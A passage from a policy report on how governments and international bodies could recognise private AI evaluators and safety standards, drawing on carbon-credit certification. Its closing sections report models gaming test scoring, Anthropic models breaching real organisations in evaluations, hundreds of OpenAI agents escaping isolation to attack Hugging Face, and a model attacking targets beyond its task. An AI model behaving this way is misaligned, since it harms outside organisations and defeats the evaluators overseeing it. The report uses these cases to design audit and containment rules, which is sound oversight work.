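### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning verifiers | Someone has to match skills and languages to projects, and verifiers lose familiarity with their clients | Generous methods and lenient schemes |
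| Pooled fees | Higher audit fees (in Gujarat, 45,000 rupees instead of about 24,000) | Careless work, unless someone checks it |
| Re-testing | A second team and more site visits | Baselines and additionality, which nobody can measure |
| Published failure rates | Little money, but schemes and applicants may resist | Whether a low rate reflects leniency or good applicants |
| Limits on switching schemes | Honest applicants may be stuck with a slow or mistaken scheme, and price competition weakens | Applicants who go to the lenient scheme first |

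Assigning verifiers and pooling their fees would not change a scheme's own incentives. Changing those would require the scheme to charge for each application instead of each approval. In the example, 100 applicants paying 10 each would bring in 1,000 whether the scheme was strict or lenient, so leniency would increase revenue only if it attracted more applicants. But small developers would have to pay before they knew the outcome, which is a disadvantage.

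In a similar arrangement, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three largest credit-rating agencies in 2008 that issuers would pay them before seeing a rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for ratings and disclose only the favourable ones, so agencies would also have to publish every rating that an issuer had paid for. An agency that has already been paid may also put less effort into accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues recommend oversight of its methods.

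Re-testing works well for anything a second team can observe. If 30 of the lenient scheme's 90 approvals should have failed and the recognising body re-tests 18 of the 90, the sample will contain six bad approvals on average. The body is almost certain to find some if it can recognise them. But if the fault usually lies in the baseline, and re-testers can recognise only one bad approval in ten, their chance of finding any drops to just under half. Even if they found one, that would not prove the scheme was lenient.

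Failure rates are easy to publish. In the example, the strict scheme would report 40% and the lenient one 10%. But *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains that certifiers often hide the names of rejected applicants because applicants fear the stigma. A recognising body could avoid most of this problem by asking for totals without names, and by asking every scheme at once so that none loses applicants by disclosing its rate.

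The totals still need careful reading because strong applicants may prefer friendlier schemes, as Lerner and Tirole predict, and a scheme can keep its failure rate low by privately discouraging weak applicants. A 10% failure rate is reassuring only if re-tests confirm the approvals.

A complete ban on switching schemes would give the first scheme too much power over an applicant. A lighter rule would require applicants to disclose any earlier refusal, and would require a second scheme that accepts them to explain in writing why it disagrees. An applicant could then escape a mistaken decision, and the recognising body would have a list of cases to re-test.

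Another possibility is to hold someone liable for false certificates. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, finds in a theoretical model that making certifiers more liable for mistakes can reduce outsiders' trust when applicants would pay almost any price for a certificate. In the model, making applicants liable for false statements strongly deters such statements and increases trust. For carbon credits, this favours penalties on developers who invent stove counts or hide unfavourable data. These penalties would do little about the inflated assumptions about wood that cause most over-crediting of stoves, because a developer who follows a generous method exactly has made no false statement.

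## How laws and programmes recognise private AI evaluators

Governments have started to use recognition in AI, but so far they have mostly decided who may check AI systems and left open which private safety standards deserve trust. An earlier proposal would have given private organisations a much larger role.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark (then at OpenAI) and Gillian Hadfield (then at the University of Toronto) proposed that governments create a market for regulation. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several private regulators, either companies or non-profits, once they had shown that their methods could achieve that outcome. Every maker of self-driving cars would have to buy regulation from one of them, but could choose which one and switch later.

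The private regulator decides how to reach the target. It might demand data from the cars, use machine learning to spot risky driving, and fine customers who ignore its instructions. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

A private regulator of this kind would be both scheme and verifier, because it would write the rules and check compliance. Clark and Hadfield want governments to judge it by its results, whereas ICAO mostly judges by procedures.

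The main argument for private regulators is that they could attract money and talent that public agencies cannot. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. Public agencies cannot match that spending, and the private bodies that write technical standards depend on volunteers lent by companies. If regulation were a business, investors would fund it, and safety researchers could leave AI companies to found regulators. Companies might also share data more freely with a private regulator under contract than with a government. One regulator could also hold licences in many countries without those countries agreeing on a single set of rules.

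Clark and Hadfield expect private regulators to compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that missed the public target would lose its licence. A government can check whether a regulator has met a target for road accidents, which are common enough to count, but this is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful regulator's customers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator's customers a 1 in 100 chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 99% for the careful regulator and 90% for the careless one, so the government could learn very little from a clean record about which was which, and would have to judge their methods instead.

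### The risk of capture

The licensed regulators might also come to serve the companies they regulate, a problem political scientists call capture. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge this risk, which arises because companies would choose and pay their own regulators. They propose that governments monitor results, keep it easy for companies to switch regulators, and perhaps cap each regulator's market share. They also expect regulators to report rivals who cheat. A government would have five or ten regulators to watch instead of, say, 1,000 companies.

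That last advantage disappears for the most advanced AI, because only a few companies build it. A government with six developers to supervise would save no effort by supervising six regulators instead. Clark and Hadfield themselves doubt that two or three customers could support a competitive market.

The example of credit rating agencies shows how much the recognition of private evaluators depends on the government's own oversight. In 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began tying financial firms' capital requirements to ratings from agencies it had approved, but it did not supervise those agencies. A 2006 law gave it more powers but still barred it from regulating their methods. By then so many rules relied on the ratings that nobody could easily withdraw an agency's approval.

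The Federal Aviation Administration let aircraft makers' employees do certification work on its behalf. A 2015 government investigation found that one inspector responsible for nearly 400 of these employees had reviewed the work of nine in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after regulators missed faults in their software. Clark and Hadfield point out that independent regulators would at least not take orders from the manufacturer.

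Medical devices are a more hopeful case. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept the same audit of a manufacturer's quality management, done by a private auditing organisation, and government observers attend some audits. Fourteen organisations had full or provisional recognition by August 2018, and the number of participating manufacturers had grown from 222 to 2,711 in about 18 months. Clark and Hadfield reason that a firm would struggle to capture five governments at once. They also say it was too early to judge the programme, and its growth shows only that manufacturers find a single audit convenient.

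England and Wales come closest to the full model. Since a 2007 Act, a government-appointed Legal Services Board has approved the bodies that regulate lawyers. The old professional associations could qualify only after separating their regulatory work from lobbying. There were nine approved regulators when Clark and Hadfield wrote.

*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model of regulators and AI companies to study how governments should reward private regulators. In the model, regulators who earn a bounty for each unsafe company they catch stop investing in better tests, because companies adjust their behaviour to how hard regulators look and bounties become scarce. The model's results support paying regulators routinely and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. The government then needs its own way of finding out what they missed.

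### California's liability shield

In February 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, describes the original bill. Each organisation applying for designation would submit a plan for auditing developers, dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and deciding when an updated model needed a new certificate. The attorney general would assess the plan and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, but could not change the plan. A designation would last three years, but the attorney general could revoke it earlier if, for example, a certified system caused significant harm or new technology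 made the organisation's methods obsolete.

The plan was in effect a private scheme, so this version would have recognised schemes much as ICAO does. But it rewarded certified developers very differently, with a legal defence. If a certified system injured somebody or damaged property, anyone sued over it could use the certificate to defeat the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional.

Certification was voluntary, so developers needed a reason to pay for it. The committee's analysis suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reason enough, and raised several objections to the shield. In one of its examples, the owner of a taxi-like fleet of self-driving cars notices serious safety problems in certified software but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the owner or the developer. The owner would even be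 better off not looking for problems, since knowing about them might make the harm seem intentional. According to the analysis, certifiers would also compete for clients by lowering their standards.

Fathom, which hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill. A group of academics and civil-society experts also supported it, arguing that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency.

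Opposition to the bill was unusually broad. Consumer lawyers said that courts could already consider a developer's compliance with a good private standard, and should not have to accept a bad one. Trade associations opposed the bill even though it would have protected their members. They complained of vague terms such as "heightened care", doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise, and wanted industry to have a role in the new organisations.

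McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a *rebuttable presumption*. A court would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence that it had not. The presumption protected only developers, so the owner of the fleet would have lost the shield's protection.

The next rewrite removed the presumption as well. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), this version replaced the attorney general with a new state commission and renamed the private bodies "independent verification organizations". The new summary no longer mentioned certifying models, so the presumption would have had little basis. The committee's objections explain why the full shield was removed. They probably counted against the presumption too, since it would still have made an injured person's case harder. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026)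 shows that the bill had its new title when the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026.

By June the commission's main task was to write standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a minimum compliance standard, which would cover what state law required, and an advanced safety standard, which would identify systems that went well beyond it. Independent experts could submit their own advanced standards for the commission to evaluate, so California would have recognised private standards as well as the people who apply them.

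The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or, in practice, regulation. Later amendments dropped the commission, both levels of standards and the route for submitting private standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September 2026.

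### The final text of SB 813

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. But the Government Operations Agency, which now runs the system, has until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law's text.

Section 8898 defines an independent verification organisation as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing assessment methods. Universities, non-profits and companies can qualify. A "covered AI audit" examines only the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

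**Section 8898.1** contains most of the agency's work. The agency must develop an application process, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants must show their qualifications and disclose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider at least four things:

- how the applicant assesses risks;
- whether it has enough technical experts;
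- how it handles conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The organisation still has an incentive to please the company so that it is hired again, which probably matters more where there are only a few large customers.

Suspension procedures must take into account false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, failure to follow appropriate standards, weak cybersecurity, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. Weak cybersecurity matters because an evaluator may hold a developer's secrets or have access to an unreleased model.

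The agency must publish its criteria, review them regularly and, where practicable, align them with existing auditing standards. It must also avoid duplicate work where it can, for instance by accepting reports that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes. This could save companies a good deal of money, though each report must be checked for what it covered and when.

**Section 8898.2** specifies whom the agency must consult and requires it to convene working groups. These must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which partly addresses the trade associations' complaint about exclusion. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature.

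**Section 8898.3** requires each designated organisation to send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report summarises the organisation's standards and methods. It also lists changes to the organisation's application and any governance or funding changes that affect its independence. The organisation may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

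The report does not have to state how many systems the organisation assessed, how many did badly, or whether any later caused harm, so the agency will learn a lot about an evaluator's procedures but very little about its results. Clark and Hadfield's proposal depended on governments measuring results as its main safeguard. The signed law keeps the private evaluators they proposed but leaves out that safeguard.

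Under Section 8898.4, no developer has to hire a designated organisation or undergo a covered audit. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable, and a designation is not an endorsement of any AI system. The only part of the liability shield that remains is a sentence saying that, in a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can show the audit to the court, but the court can decide that it was inadequate. The consumer lawyers had said in 2025 that courts could already do this.

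Dropping the liability shield was probably right, because injured people would have lost claims in exchange for certificates of unknown quality. But developers now have little reason to take part, since a California developer, unlike an airline under CORSIA, can ignore the official list entirely. The original bill also would have made designations expire after three years. The signed text has no such limit, so the agency will have to prove a fault to end a poor designation.

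### The auditor registry in AB 1405

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote it and had worked with McNerney on both bills. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering.

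To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its certifications, a list of the state laws it audits against, and an operating procedure that names the standards it uses. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence before registering it. Registration is therefore much weaker evidence of quality than a designation under SB 813, although of the two, only registration is required to do business.

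The law controls auditors mainly through rules of conduct:

- Auditors may not review their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest that could impair their judgement.
- A person who held a responsible job at the company in the area under audit must wait twelve months before joining an audit of it.
- Nobody may seek a job with the company while auditing it.
- Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years.
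- Audit reports must disclose anything within the scope that the auditor did not examine, and any important gaps in access.

The last rule is especially useful for AI. An evaluator who had two days with a model and could not see its safeguards might honestly report finding no danger. If the report also states those limits, readers can see how little that finding means. However, the company is the only party to whom the auditor must give the report, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

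Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's own rules. This avoids duplication, and accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest. But an accounting licence is not evidence that its holder can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate and remove the auditor from its register, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the fault or contest the decision. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

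The registry may be expensive. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of it. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford this, but a small group of researchers with a better test might not be able to.

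The two laws only partly overlap. An organisation designated under SB 813 must register from 2029 if it also wants to do compliance audits. One that only assesses risks may not have to register, because SB 813 does not require designated organisations to audit compliance with state law.

It is also unclear how many covered audits there will be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2026 that the state had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, although several bills had included one at some stage. Hardly anyone therefore has to hire the auditors that California's rules cover. Business groups had objected that the profession lacked standards and oversight. California has now begun to create both, which could make it easier to pass a requirement later.

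### Required audits in Illinois and in Congress

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. The bill requires developers of large AI models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the California committee reported in July that Governor JB Pritzker intended to sign it.

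The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, and its report must describe the audit's methods, the developer's internal controls and any material departures from the law. State officials can obtain the full report, and the public gets a summary.

According to the committee, SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but does not set up a body to approve them. No one approves a private safety standard either, because each developer writes its own plan, which may be weak.

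The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026, would combine the two states' approaches. A federal centre would license independent verification organisations, review their audit results and revoke licences. Large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation twice a year. The organisation would check both whether the developer had followed its safety plan and whether the plan was adequate.

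### Recognising a verifier and recognising a standard

Recognising a verifier, like accrediting one, means judging whether it is competent and independent, while recognising a standard means judging whether its requirements are good enough. California recognises verifiers. An applicant's proposed methods will influence the agency's decision, but the agency will designate the organisation, not the methods.

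ISO, the international standards organisation, has separate standards for organisations that work with AI and for the bodies that certify them. ISO/IEC 42001, published with its sister body IEC in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. Private certification bodies audit companies against it. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, and a national accreditation body can use it to decide whether one is competent. Accreditation recognises the certification body, but ISO/IEC 42001 itself gains public recognition only if a government accepts its certificates for an official purpose.

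Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme also belongs on the verifier's side of this line, since it accredits testers.

Under the European Union's AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI systems may certify their own compliance. Others need a certificate from a *notified body*, a private or public certifier that a member state has designated. This applies to some biometric systems and to products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check under existing product law. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal that now covers events up to 2025, also puts critical infrastructure in this group, citing the Commission's original draft, but the Act as adopted lets those providers assess themselves.

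Under the Act, the European Commission can also ask Europe's private standards bodies to write *harmonised standards*, and authorities then presume that a company following them complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. California's presumption would instead have helped developers in lawsuits from injured people. Work on the standards began in 2023, and *Regulatory Markets* expected it to finish in 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, so notified bodies will have to wait for much of their work.

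The EU used a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office published the code in July 2025, after leading months of consultation with companies, academics and civil society. On 1 August the Commission assessed it as an adequate way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign. The code commits them to publish more about how they test their models and which outside evaluators they use.

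The Commission recognised a standard but no verifier. Its assessment was also less independent than ICAO's assessment of Gold Standard, because the Commission's own office had organised the drafting of the code. That made a rejection unlikely, though it also let the Commission deal with weaknesses before the code was finished.

| Arrangement | What gains recognition | Who grants it | Against what | Legal effect |
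|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Verifiers | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary; courts may consider audits |
| California AB 1405 | Verifiers, through registration | The same agency | Required information, then rules of conduct | Only registered auditors may sell covered audits from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Neither | The developer picks its auditor | General auditing standards | Large developers need a yearly audit |
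| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Verifiers | National accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 42006 | None, unless a law or contract adds one |
| EU notified bodies | Verifiers | Member states | The AI Act's rules on competence and independence | Some high-risk systems need their certificate |
| EU harmonised standards | Standards | European Commission | The AI Act's requirements | Presumption of compliance |
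| EU code of practice | A standard | European Commission | The Act's duties for general-purpose models | Signatories can use it to show compliance |

The White House took a looser approach with a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it, but it is not legally enforceable.

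Recognition, in the sense used here, requires someone other than the company to judge whether an auditor is competent, so hiring an external auditor is not enough. The accord could still create customers for California's designated organisations, since all six companies could choose their auditors from the state's list once it exists, though SB 813 would not require them to.

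## Designing international recognition of AI evaluation and safety standards

An AI developer can release a model in dozens of countries on the same day, but California's designations, the Illinois audit and the EU's code of practice each apply in one jurisdiction. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) reports that companies are unsure which rules to follow and which firms to hire to check their compliance. An international body could recognise evaluators or standards once, for every country that wanted to rely on them. Proposals for such a body differ mainly over whether it should judge governments, companies or auditors.

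### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The organization would agree minimum standards with national regulators and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Participating countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

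Trager and colleagues borrow from ICAO's safety work, not from CORSIA. ICAO audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. They also borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The task force checks 11 outcomes as well as the text of a country's laws, and Trager and colleagues expect the AI organisation to assess outcomes too.

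The plan has the international organisation assess countries rather than companies, partly to protect secrets. Governments with leading AI companies would not want foreign inspectors inside those companies, and under this plan only the national regulator needs to go in. A small country that cannot afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, and the country would then enforce the findings itself.

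The plan also has an unusual enforcement mechanism. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement takes political effort, which each government would prefer to leave to others. If certification required every country to write the trade ban into its own law, the ban would apply by default, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch and could collapse if one large market left.

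Under this arrangement, the organisation would recognise national regulators instead of schemes, and withdrawing recognition would be even harder than it is for carbon schemes. If the organisation found that the United States or China supervised its developers badly, other countries would have to either give up much of the most advanced AI or ignore the finding. Trager and colleagues note that the leading powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation.

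A certified country can license its developers and require outside tests, but somebody still has to make the technical judgement of whether those tests are any good.

### What the safety institutes have agreed

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024, has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States but not China. In July 2026 it published its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026).

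The network advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test. It also advises them to consider whether a model has already seen the questions in training, and to compare automatic grading with human grading on a representative sample. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another is capable of.

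A recognising body could turn much of this into minimum criteria. However, the guidance covers only automated tests, in which a program, often another AI model, grades the answers. It omits tests of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools), attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, trials of whether AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, and the interpretation of results. A body worried about catastrophic harm would need most of what it omits. The network's members will pay particular attention to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of the network's meeting in Seoul.

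The members also have national interests. In February, NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American member, called the consensus behind this work "preliminary" and said its centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". If the network ever assessed private schemes, a decision on an American or French scheme would attract the same suspicions as a vote in ICAO's Council.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving the institutes much more power. It recommends a treaty requiring audits for any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing. The audits would cover the model, its security and the company's governance. A network of institutes would oversee them and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This is closer to central operation than to recognition, because public institutes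 would make the final decision on individual models.

Governments would first have to agree on the amount of computing above which the treaty applies. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the lowest threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold would also become outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing.

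Scholefield and colleagues also quote the UK institute's 2024 statement that evaluations could not yet act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. Evaluators have improved their methods since then, but the warning still matters for private schemes, which may well have less access to models than a government. Recognised schemes should therefore certify something more modest than safety.

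### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much an auditor can claim. The levels grade how deeply the auditor has looked, not how safe the company is. The paper comes from AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, and more than 25 other organisations, though its authors don't all endorse every claim.

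| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests from outside the model, with some safeguards switched off | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
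| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments being made soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

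ICAO treats every eligible tonne alike, but audit levels would let a government accept a brief audit for one purpose and require a deeper one for another. However, companies may advertise the level as a safety grade, even though it describes the depth of the audit and an AAL-2 audit could find terrible safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe, for example when a developer takes a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat and connects it to tools that let it work alone for hours.

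They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that does this for the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, inspect audits, perhaps by having another auditor repeat them, and revoke auditors' accreditation. Several governments could appoint its board members so that its standards had authority in more than one country.

Developers have been more reserved about outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, says its members use them "where appropriate", which leaves much to the companies' judgment.

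### The carbon criteria applied to AI

Trager and colleagues took their model from aviation safety, shipping and finance, and Brundage and colleagues took theirs mainly from financial auditing. The carbon market offers another model. The rest of this section works through an invented example, which comes from none of these proposals, in which an international body assesses private AI evaluation schemes much as ICAO assesses Gold Standard. Its criteria might look like this:

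| ICAO's criterion | Counterpart for AI | What a scheme would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Governance | Two years of operation, insurance, and a public account of who funds it |
| Accredited, independent verification | Independent evaluators | Technical skill, no stake in the developer, and pay that does not depend on the result |
| Public methods | Published methods with private questions | What each test measures and how evaluators score it, with the questions open to the body in confidence |
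| Conservative measurement | Access to the model | Tests with safeguards off, good tools and enough time, so that a low score does not just reflect a weak attempt |
| Registry | Register of certificates | The exact model version, tools and safeguards that the evaluator tested |
| Environmental and social safeguards | Secure testing | Containment that keeps the model away from real systems, and protection for the developer's secrets |
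| Permanence | Re-testing after updates | Certificates that lapse when the system changes materially |
| Leakage | Disclosure of untested systems | A statement of which other models, including internal ones, the certificate does not cover |
| Compensation for reversals | Incident reporting | Prompt notice of accidents, harm and mistaken results |

Some of these pairs match more closely than others. A scheme's governance is much the same subject in both fields. Incident reporting is a poor counterpart to compensation, because reporting an accident doesn't undo it.

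Additionality has no counterpart in AI certification, because an AI certificate describes a system rather than a change that somebody paid for. The ban on double counting becomes just a bookkeeping rule that a developer may not use one model's certificate to sell another.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose that a management scheme and a testing scheme apply for recognition. The management scheme certifies how a developer handles risk, including who may approve a release and how staff record incidents. The testing scheme certifies the results of three kinds of test: whether a model can break into computer networks, whether it can help with biological weapons, and whether it disobeys instructions when it seems to be unobserved.

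The testing scheme has operated for three years, publishes its methods and uses five accredited evaluators. On a first reading, it meets most of the criteria. The assessors then find that one developer pays 45% of the fees the scheme collects.

Brundage and colleagues report that other industries usually consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. But if six developers bought equal amounts of testing, each would provide about 17% of the fees, so the scheme would fail even the 15% limit. The body decides to require public disclosure of each developer's share and asks the scheme to consider pooling its fees.

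The assessors also find that the scheme has no rule for models that cheat, which they define as earning credit through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models complete long tasks, faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

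METR did not consider these figures robust. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) had already warned in May that METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Even so, METR's highest figure for the same model is about 24 times its lowest. If a certificate required a time horizon below 40 hours, two competent evaluators with different rules on cheating could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

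When a figure is in doubt, a carbon assessor would ask for the conservative one, which yields fewer credits. For AI, the conservative choice depends on what the reader wants to know. A government worried about danger should lean towards counting successful cheating as ability, since a model that can get around a test may be able to get around other controls. A hospital that wants to know whether the model can do a job should count cheating as failure. The body therefore tells the scheme to publish results under both rules and to state which rule it used to reach its verdict.

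Test questions can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers had long used to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the full set), had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

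Faulty checks make a model look weaker than it is, while leaked questions make it look stronger, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June update to a well-known mathematics test corrected errors in 42% of its problems.

In a test of dangerous abilities, an automatic grader that rejects correct answers is more worrying than one that accepts wrong answers, because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Fewer outsiders can notice mistakes when a scheme keeps its questions private. The body therefore requires experts who did not write the tasks to attempt a sample of them and compare the automatic grades with their own.

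### Keeping tests away from real systems

Evaluators who test whether a model can break into computers can cause real break-ins if they contain it badly, whereas a verifier who inspects stoves in Malawi is unlikely to hurt anyone. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

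The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another cyber evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them. Cheating and escape were therefore part of the same event, and a body that assessed scoring and containment separately might miss the connection.

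These accidents also reduced testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted external cyber evaluations afterwards. A scheme with poor containment can therefore make it harder for careful evaluators to get access.

Testing in simulation is safer because it can reveal dangerous behaviour without harming real organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task, without instructions to do so, in 29.2% of runs.

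In the example, the testing scheme requires evaluators to use "appropriate isolation" but has never inspected their facilities. The scheme would pass if the body asked only whether it had procedures in place, as ICAO tends to do. The body instead requires an independent inspection of every evaluator's test environment, an emergency procedure for stopping a test, and that any escape be reported within a day. It will not accept a plan or promise in place of the inspection.

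### The decision and the certificate

The body excludes the biological tests from the scheme's scope because they consist only of written questions. Scholefield and colleagues explain that a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a weapon. The body also excludes the tests of disobedience because the scheme cannot show that models behave the same way in its tests as in ordinary use.

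For the network-intrusion tests, the scheme receives conditional recognition. Before it can issue recognised certificates, it must:

- publish results under both rules on cheating;
- have outsiders check a sample of its tasks and grades;
- pass the containment inspections;
- end a certificate when the developer changes the model, gives it new tools or loosens its safeguards.

Seven months later the scheme submits its evidence. The outside experts have found faulty checks in 6 of its 46 tasks, and the scheme has removed them. Four of the five evaluators pass the inspection. The fifth's test network is still connected to the public internet, so the body recognises the scheme only for the other four.

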